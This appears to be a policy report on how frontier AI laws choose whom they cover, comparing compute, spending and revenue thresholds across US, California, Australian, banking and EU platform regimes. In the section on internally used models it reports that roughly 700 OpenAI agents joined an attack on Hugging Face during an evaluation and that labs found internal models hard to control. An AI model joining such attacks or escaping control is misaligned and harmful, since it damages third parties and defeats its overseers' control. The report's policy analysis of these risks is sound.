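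As algorithms improve, models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. At that rate, an ability that required 10^26 FLOP then would require about 5 × 10^24 by December 2026, which is below even the European threshold. Regulators could in principle correct for this by measuring "effective compute", much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it.

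Reasoning models weaken the link further because they use more inference compute, the computation a model needs to produce its answers after training. Suppose company A's model has 400 billion parameters and performs two operations per parameter for each token it writes. A reply of 1,000 tokens then takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first reasons for 100,000 tokens, the total is about 8 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly a hundred times as much. The answer may be far better, but the training compute on which the law depends has not changed.

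OpenAI's small reasoning models are good evidence of this effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of its release. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If so, it would have fallen below both the Californian and European thresholds, despite being among the best models available in subjects relevant to cyberattacks.

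Arnold and Bernardo reply that training compute still matters because, of two models with the same inference compute, the one with more training compute tends to perform better. This helps explain why a compute threshold can still work as a rough filter for models of the same generation. But a company can give a small model much more inference compute, and Anthropic's figures suggest that developers also differ considerably in how efficiently they train.

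Transformer suggests adding reinforcement learning or inference compute to the total, or covering any model with abilities similar to those of one above the threshold. European law already counts reinforcement learning as part of training. Counting inference is harder, because customers choose how long a model works on their problems. Versions of SB 1047 included a clause on similar abilities, but such a clause again raises the difficulty of measuring abilities. Transformer calls it "a bit of a fudge" but thinks a fast-moving industry may need one.

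Distillation can reduce training compute further. Suppose a developer trains a model of 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and company A's larger model generated a tenth of that text. Training the small model takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text adds about 8 × 10^23. Even if the developer counts both, as the European Commission expects for private synthetic data, the total is about a quarter of the European threshold. The Center for Data Innovation adds that developers can also shrink a finished model by removing some of its parameters or storing them less precisely.

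Under a company trigger, company A's duties can include the small model if A distills it itself and spends enough to be covered. If a start-up instead distills the model from A's published outputs, the chip time may cost only about $3 million at $2 an hour, and neither a spending threshold nor a compute threshold would apply.

The price of using a model at a given level of performance is also falling, and faster than for any other transformative technology, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price was falling about 13-fold a year. A company or a criminal with a fixed budget can therefore run a reasoning model for longer, or run more copies of it. The estimate covers the cost of answering questions, so it does not directly show how much training compute a dangerous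 model needs.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pause at agreed limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until they can better understand and monitor their models. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text after pretraining, so it would reflect better algorithms as well as more compute. In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but warned that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn tasks such as coding and solving science problems. A legal trigger based on loss would therefore miss much of what makes reasoning models capable.

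### Small laboratories and open-weight models

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company trigger may be too narrow. If dangerous abilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and rules for a few large developers would not be enough. They say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. They recommend making essential infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using the most advanced AI.

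Dangerous abilities have since spread somewhat. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

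*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, in a controlled test by Epoch AI. The model found the weaknesses by analyzing security patches that had not yet reached users. Anyone who downloads the model could attempt the same thing, and no duty on its developer would stop them.

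This evidence counts against relying on a company trigger alone, but compute thresholds are not a full solution either. A small laboratory may stay below 10^26 FLOP through efficient training or distillation. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more such laboratories, along with many harmless models. Specialised models can require much less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery program, MegaSyn, to look for poisons, and it generated designs for tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours. Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, though regulators may find it hard to verify how much of the training data was biological.

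Duties on the largest developers would still help with models from smaller ones. Ball argues that rules for the frontier give governments a preview of abilities that many more people will soon have. If similar open-weight models follow a public release by about three months, officials would have roughly that long to prepare. Reports that begin during training, or when a company first uses a model internally, would give them longer. Either way, officials would get no warning if a laboratory not covered by the law reached a dangerous ability first.

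### Models that a company uses only internally

A law can cover internal models whether it regulates models or companies. When the duty begins matters most. It begins at the start of training under SB 53, but in China only when a company offers a service to the public. A company-based law would have the same gap as China's if it defined large developers by their sales and required reports only when they released a product.

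Using research spending to decide which companies to regulate has an advantage because it does not depend on a sale or on the compute used for any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. The danger might come from that model, from the company's trading strategy, or from other models that are too small to meet a compute threshold. A duty on the company could require it to assess all of these together.

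Models can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face from inside an evaluation. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

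*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack and that Senator Wiener considers this a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

One explanation for the gap is the law's narrow definition of an incident. Another comes from McCandlish, who said, according to IT之家, that relying on the threshold of 10^26 FLOP had left the event outside regulation. If the models involved were below the threshold, widening the definition would not be enough, because SB 53 mainly covers models above it. The reporting duty would also have to cover a large developer's smaller models, as it could under a company-based law.

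Regular reports on internal models would require more trust than reports on public ones, because customers and researchers can check a developer's claims by testing a public model but not an internal one. A regulator could use a spending threshold to decide which companies to ask, but not to check whether their answers were complete. Inspections or independent auditors would therefore matter more for internal models than for public ones.

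### Combining the triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could also use a model to determine which companies it covers, then regulate everything risky that those companies do. For example, training one model with 10^26 FLOP could make a developer responsible for the security of its research, its internal use of AI and its smaller models. They call this a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

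A law can also combine a compute threshold with a spending threshold by requiring both or by accepting either. SB 53 requires both of its thresholds for the full set of duties, with revenue in place of spending. The difference is large, as a comparison using 10^26 FLOP and $1 billion in yearly research spending shows:

| Developer | Compute only | Spending only | Both required | Either sufficient |
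|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $2 billion, and its largest model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Spends $300 million, and its largest model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Spends $3 million distilling another company's model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Requiring both conditions leaves out the first two developers, although one has a very large research programme and the other a very large model. That may be reasonable if the main aim is to limit paperwork, but it is harder to defend if the aim is to find dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting from the law's purpose when choosing a threshold, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends independent thresholds for cost and compute.

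If the law covered developers that met either condition, the spending condition would cover large developers even when they train efficiently, and would let the law apply to their smaller and internal models. The compute condition would cover a small laboratory that trains an unusually large model. That laboratory might need lighter duties than a company with billions of dollars, but its duties should at least include a risk assessment, which SB 53 does not require from smaller frontier developers.

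Anthropic recommends a different compromise, which would keep the focus on large developers but lower the compute threshold for their models to 10^25 FLOP. AB 1 takes a similar approach but measures a developer's size by research spending instead of revenue. Either proposal would probably cover many of the efficient models that SB 53 misses. But a large developer's distilled models could still fall below the new threshold and be exempt, unless the duties applied to all of its models.

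Lawmakers will need to update whatever combination they choose. Arnold and Bernardo recommend regular reviews by a body with enough expertise, and a clause stating the law's purpose so that officials cannot extend it to ordinary chatbots. Spending thresholds will also need updating, though probably less often, because a company may be able to stay at the frontier with less than $1 billion a year if training becomes much cheaper.

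Covering the start-up in the last row of the table would require a trigger based on what its model can do. Arnold and Bernardo favour supplementing compute thresholds with capability tests, but a duty that depended on the start-up's own tests would give it a reason not to run them. Regulators could avoid this by testing released models themselves, as Epoch AI did with GLM 5.3. But if the start-up had published the model's parameters, people might already have downloaded copies that no regulator could recall.

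## Proposals in the United States Congress and in Australia

The main proposals in the United States Congress also combine training compute with company size, but each measures size differently. Congress has passed none of them. The proposals would displace state laws as well as add another set of definitions to those of California, New York and Illinois.

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that it would make "large frontier developers" write and implement risk plans before releasing new models. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* describes these developers as, roughly, laboratories that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual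 revenue. California's SB 53 uses the same two thresholds.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as an offshoot of the June draft. In September, *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

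The third text became public on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework. In that framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommends a lower compute threshold than the two House texts set.

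| | House draft of June | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Company size for the main duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over 36 months | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development |
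| Risk framework | Published | Published, and meeting federal minimum requirements | Published |
| Outside review | Twice a year, by licensed organisations | A yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers by licensed organisations | Regular reviews, which the evaluator publishes |
| Incident reports | To a federal AI centre | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |

The June draft would give the government more information about what developers do but no power to stop them. As IAPP's *A view from DC* points out, it relies on private audits after training and gives no federal agency a veto over a model's release. Both later texts include a way to block a dangerous model.

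### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The bill's text, in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier developer much as California does. Each higher tier adds duties to those of the tier below:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a risk framework, hire a compliance auditor every year and register with the Department of Commerce. Every three months it must send the department a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models.
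- A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, must also hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate.

AI spending means whatever a company pays to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI, however its accounts treat the cost. This is easier to calculate than the research spending in California's AB 1, because a company does not have to separate frontier AI from its other AI work. It would still have to divide the pay of engineers who also do non-AI work.

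Commerce would apply the size test on the first day of every month. Company A from the California example earns $400 million in 2026 and releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in March 2027. If the FRONTIER Act applied in full by then, and A's AI spending over the previous three years reached $1 billion in mid-August, A would become a large developer on 1 September. It would have 90 days, until 30 November, to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register. Under SB 53, A would not become a large developer until January 2028, but it would then have no time to prepare. A could also leave the federal tier in any month, for example when an expensive training run becomes more than three years old.

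The sponsors' summary of the bill, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes the higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", but a company must also meet the revenue condition. A laboratory that spends $3 billion over three years and sells almost nothing stays in the lowest tier, as it does in California. Few companies with a successful product would have revenue below the $50 million threshold, so the condition mainly benefits laboratories that do not offer their models to others.

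The lowest tier has no real duty to assess risk. Every frontier developer's report must include its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, but only large developers need a framework, so a smaller one could report that it had made no such assessments.

The definition of an affiliate may also need correcting. The bill adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's own, but it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court might well reject this odd reading, but a company just above $1 billion would have a reason to argue for it.

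### What large developers would have to show

California lets each developer choose its own safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers could remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but would have to send the Under Secretary the full version, which California only requires them to keep.

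The Under Secretary would publish a list of the large developers that have registered. As in New York, the list would not have to name their models. An unregistered developer would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

For very large developers, the licensed organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The three state laws contain no comparable standard. This standard is difficult to apply because a model that saves millions of people time at work could pass despite a higher chance of disaster than a less useful model. Each organisation would propose its own methods when applying for a licence. The duty to hire one would begin at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organisation able to do the work, so a shortage of qualified applicants would delay the duty.

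The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does, including any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would fit this definition much more easily, but only if the models involved had used more than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish's account suggests they had not.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. This power would apply to frontier developers of every size.

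### Thresholds that officials could only raise

The Under Secretary could issue regulations to increase the bill's figures for compute, revenue and AI spending, but not to reduce them. A review would take place at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. This requirement conflicts with the limit on the Under Secretary's power. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but if the Under Secretary concluded that models below 10^26 FLOP were dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to add them.

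The one-way rule does protect companies from an official who wants to regulate more of the industry than Congress intended. Congress could keep much of that protection and still allow reductions, for example by barring regulators from lowering the threshold below 10^25 FLOP.

Anthropic's framework recommends that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. It adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

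### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic's framework covers some developers that the FRONTIER Act would treat lightly. Developers can meet its size condition through revenue or research spending, so a laboratory with no sales is covered if it spends more than $1 billion a year on research and trains a model using more than 10^25 FLOP. Covered developers would publish a safety framework, documentation for each model that is materially more capable or has weaker safeguards than earlier ones, and a report on their overall risks every six months. This report would include internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

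The leaked bill appears weaker than the framework. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the leaked bill, evaluators could certify themselves instead of applying for a licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Since developers may pay their evaluators, self-certification would let developers choose the least demanding one. The framework warns about this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign them at random in high-stakes cases.

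To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim nevertheless considers the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

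Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft was a "translation" of the framework and did not include everything the company wanted. He defended the courts' role as a guard against abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length and rejects Cimino's comparison with workplace safety, because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz would let the government stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

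### Sacks's objection to 10^25 FLOP

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticised the draft's compute threshold the day after the leak. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of his post, in which he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* summarises his argument that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals.

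Sacks is right that start-ups can reach 10^25 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, that much training costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford today. More companies will be able to afford it as chips become cheaper. His prediction would be plausible if compute were the only condition.

His figure for leading models is less convincing. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July used about half that much compute. Some leading Claude models used less than a tenth, which puts them within a factor of ten of the threshold.

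The size condition in Anthropic's framework is a larger problem for the objection. A start-up that spends $11 million on a training run, or even $300 million a year on research, is exempt as long as its AI revenue does not exceed $500 million, a threshold that rises with inflation. Anthropic describes the bill as a translation of the framework, which implies that the bill keeps this condition. If so, it would not cover most start-ups. Sacks's criticism would be justified if the bill dropped the condition.

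Some established software companies could still be covered. Suppose a company has $600 million in AI revenue and fine-tunes an open-weight model that another developer trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The framework covers companies that "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 FLOP but does not specify whether fine-tuning counts as developing. If fine-tuning counts, the number of covered companies could grow quickly as AI becomes part of ordinary software. The drafters could prevent this by counting only the compute a company uses itself, or by adopting a test like the European Commission's one-third rule.

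Cimino's October reply did not answer Sacks on this point. It addressed four criticisms, including one about "risk thresholds", but in response to that one he defended the amount of harm that would justify blocking a model, which the draft takes from California law. McCandlish's December figures are the best evidence Anthropic has offered for the lower threshold, since a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of the company's own recent models.

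### What would happen to the state laws

The June draft would override, or pre-empt, state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while apparently leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says it would also displace a California law that requires companies to summarise their training data, and reports that the Republican representative Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter".

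The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and apply their general laws. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets and mentions no three-year limit.

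Because the federal and state size tests differ, some companies would lose duties and others would gain them. California requires a developer with $600 million in annual revenue, a model above 10^26 FLOP and $800 million in AI spending over three years to publish a risk framework. The FRONTIER Act would place that developer in its lowest tier, where no framework is required. A developer with $100 million in annual revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending would need a framework under the FRONTIER Act but not in California.

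If pre-emption took effect immediately, the state duties would also end before the federal ones began, because large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. The sponsors could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement applied.

Pre-emption would also affect California's new bills. AB 1's incident deadlines and state-assigned evaluators would fall within the subjects reserved for federal law. SB 27's limit on the share of computing used for frontier research is harder to classify, because it does not cover transparency, audits or reporting.

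Anthropic's framework opposes pre-emption unless federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposes. The leaked draft went further than this position allows. Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, even though the federal power to do so would be hard to use. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to revise the wording. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

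### A ban based on what a system can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, uses a different kind of trigger. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. An article in the magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), objects that the ban would cover AI already in use.

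This kind of trigger covers an efficient model from a small laboratory as readily as an expensive one from a large company. But it requires a developer to know before training what the finished model will be able to do, which, unlike compute, nobody can calculate. The developer can extrapolate from smaller models and test the new one at intervals during training, but some abilities appear suddenly, and a finished model can gain others when somebody gives it new tools.

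This uncertainty is more serious for a ban than for a safety-assurance duty. A duty to assess and report can begin when a test finds the trait. Under a ban, a developer may learn from the test that it has already built an illegal system, so it has a reason not to run the test. A ban would work better if developers that found a listed trait could report it and shut the model down without penalty.

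The bill has not become law, and it too will lapse when this Congress ends. Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

### The White House's voluntary reviews

The federal government already reviews some models under an executive order that President Trump signed in early June, days before the House draft appeared. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the order's title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security." The order's reviews of frontier models are voluntary for developers, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026).

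Unlike the other laws, a voluntary review imposes no duty on developers. However officials define a frontier model, the government examines one only if its developer agrees. This avoids disputes over whether a model falls just above or below a threshold. But the reviews may miss the developers with the most to hide, and outsiders cannot infer anything about a model's risk from its absence.

The government may have more influence in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Mowshowitz cites Anthropic's model Fable 5 as evidence that officials can already have a model taken down, but he says the ad hoc way they did so damaged relations with allies. He would prefer a formal procedure that developers could quickly challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act would create one and make it the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

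### Australia's plan

Australia's plan of November 2026 would create a new regulator for frontier AI companies that do business in the country. These companies would have to undergo independent evaluation and report incidents. The plan is not yet law, and the criteria for which companies it covers have not been set, so developers cannot yet tell whether they will owe these duties.

Basing coverage on business in Australia makes sense for a country whose residents mostly use models that foreign companies trained elsewhere, but it raises questions that a law based only on training would avoid. A laboratory that sells subscriptions to Australians clearly does business there, but one that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download may have no Australian customers, even though Australians can run the model. A laboratory that has not yet released its newest model may do business in Australia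 only through its older ones. The criteria will have to specify whether the duties extend to the new model, since the attack on Hugging Face began during a developer's own tests.

If Australia adds a revenue threshold, it will also have to choose between worldwide and local revenue. A worldwide threshold would cover the largest developers as soon as they entered the market. A local threshold would exempt a company with few Australian sales, even though its model could be just as dangerous to Australians as a popular one. South Korea uses both worldwide revenue and the number of local users to decide which foreign companies need a representative. Australia could use a similar test to decide whom its regulator should contact, while basing the safety duties on the models.

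## How banking and online-platform laws list the firms they cover

Australia could settle who is covered by naming the companies its new regulator will supervise, as some financial and online-platform regulators already do. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council can place a large nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision after judging how dangerous the company is. No companies are on its list now. In the European Union, the European Commission names the online platforms and search engines that owe the heaviest duties under the Digital Services Act, relying mainly on a count of users. Its list has 28 services, including ChatGPT.

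### How the Council designates a company

In 2008, problems at the insurer AIG and the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers spread through the financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?* explains that none of them was a commercial bank and that no regulator effectively supervised the safety of any of them as a whole. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its members include the heads of the main federal financial regulators.

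A company is eligible for designation if at least 85 per cent of its revenue or assets come from or relate to financial activities. The Council can then designate it if serious financial distress at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States. The Council can also designate it if the size, concentration or links with other firms of its activities could threaten that stability, whether or not the company is in distress.

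The Act lists ten factors that the Council must weigh, such as the company's debt, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already regulate it, and the Council can add other "risk-related" factors. The Act attaches no figure to any of them, so a company can't calculate whether it will be designated. To designate a company, the Council needs a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary's, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026).

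Under 2012 guidance, the Council reviewed companies in three stages. It first applied the same numerical thresholds to a broad group of companies, using public data and data that regulators already held. It then studied the most important cases more closely. It did not tell a company that it was under review, or invite it to submit evidence, until the third stage.

A designated company must meet the Federal Reserve's requirements on capital, access to cash, risk management and planning for its own failure. Because these duties apply to the whole company, the regime appeals to people who want to regulate AI developers as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with financial firms in their proposal.

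### Why a court removed MetLife from the list

The Council has designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. In July 2013, it told MetLife, an insurer, that its review of the company had reached the third stage. MetLife's representatives met the Council's staff 12 times over the next year, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014, 17 months after the first notice, the Council voted 9–1 to designate MetLife.

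MetLife sued. The federal judge who heard the case, Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, cancelled the designation. The Act allowed her to ask only whether the Council's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that normally favours the agency. She found three faults:

- The 2012 guidance promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. The Council assumed that MetLife was already in distress and examined only the consequences, while denying that it had changed its approach.
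- The guidance defined a threat as something that could significantly damage the broader economy. The Council added up what other firms stood to lose, without deducting MetLife's collateral, and never estimated their actual losses or explained how those would harm the economy.
- The Council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The company put the cost in the billions and argued that such a burden could itself make it more vulnerable.

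The Council could have avoided the first fault fairly easily, since an agency may depart from its guidance if it admits the change and gives good reasons. Avoiding the second would have required more analysis. The third is harder to avoid for any regulator that designates firms before setting their detailed duties. The Council would have had to estimate the cost of specific standards that the Federal Reserve had not yet written for MetLife.

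MetLife disputed even the numerical part of the test. More than 30 per cent of its assets were abroad, and it argued that its foreign business did not count as "financial", which would have put it below the 85 per cent threshold. Collyer rejected this argument. The government later dropped its appeal against her judgment, according to Dinwoodie (2024), so no higher court decided whether the Council had to consider cost.

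### From companies to activities and back

The Council itself removed the other three companies. GE Capital left in 2016 after a restructuring that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, called "radical surgery". The U.S. Treasury said the changes had significantly reduced the danger from the company, and Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation a "two-way process".

The Council must review every designation at least once a year. It removed AIG's designation in 2017 and Prudential's in 2018. The AIG vote was 6–3, according to the law firm Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017). The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports that AIG expected to save $150 million a year in compliance costs.

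Dodd-Frank also gives the Council a different tool. It can recommend that existing regulators tighten their standards for a financial activity, whichever companies engage in it. Kress (2019) calls this the activities-based approach and designation the entity-based one. The Council's guidance has moved back and forth between them:

| Guidance | Activities first? | Weighs costs and benefits? | Assesses how likely distress is? | What counts as a threat |
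|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No | No | Promised, but not done for MetLife | Significant damage to the economy |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Severe damage to the economy |
| 2023 | No | No | No | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy |
| Proposed in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Severe damage to the economy |

The main argument for regulating activities first is that several firms may be doing the same risky thing. If the Council regulates only one, business may move to its competitors, which have lower compliance costs. Existing regulators also tend to know more about the companies and markets. The Council admits in the Federal Register that its proposed approach may delay action where designation would work better.

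The proposal would add another step before designation. The Council would identify what the company or its regulators could do to remove the threat and generally expect them to deal with it within 180 days. This could solve the problem without a lawsuit, but would lengthen a process that took 17 months in MetLife's case.

In *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC's Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission and sits on the Council, went further. He called the designation of non-banks "misguided from the start" and warned that an activist Council could use it to punish companies. The advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform disagrees, saying the 2019 guidance made designation nearly impossible.

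The Council had not finalized the 2026 proposal by mid-July, when it discussed public comments on it, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports votes on the budget and the minutes at the 29 September meeting, but none on the guidance. The 2023 version therefore appears to remain in force.

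The Financial Stability Oversight Council's willingness to designate nonbank companies may matter more than its guidance on designation. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the Council has designated no company in more than a decade. That includes the 14 months between November 2023, when new guidance made designation easier, and the change of administration in January 2025. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the financial agencies' inspectors general (CIGFO), found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had selected no company for the committee to consider.

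Other committees kept monitoring the financial system and may have found no company that needed designating, so the Council's empty list does not prove that it has failed. But each recent administration has been able to make designation easier or harder without a new law. H.R. 3682, a bill in Congress, would make part of the stricter approach permanent by requiring the Council to consider alternatives before designating a company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

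### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act leaves the European Commission much less to decide. Online platforms and search engines, except those run by small companies, must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. If the number reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission designates the service and adds it to a public list. The Commission can use other information if a company publishes no figure or an unconvincing one. A service leaves the list after a full year below the threshold.

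The additional duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. By then, the company must have assessed the systemic risks of its service, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, and must take steps to reduce them. It must also pay for an independent audit every year and publish the audit report and its risk assessment, with confidential information removed. The list is organized by service, so a company with several large services has several entries.

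On 31 August 2026 the Commission added the platforms Reddit and Roblox to the list, along with ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine. The law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 designated services in total. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot among them, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

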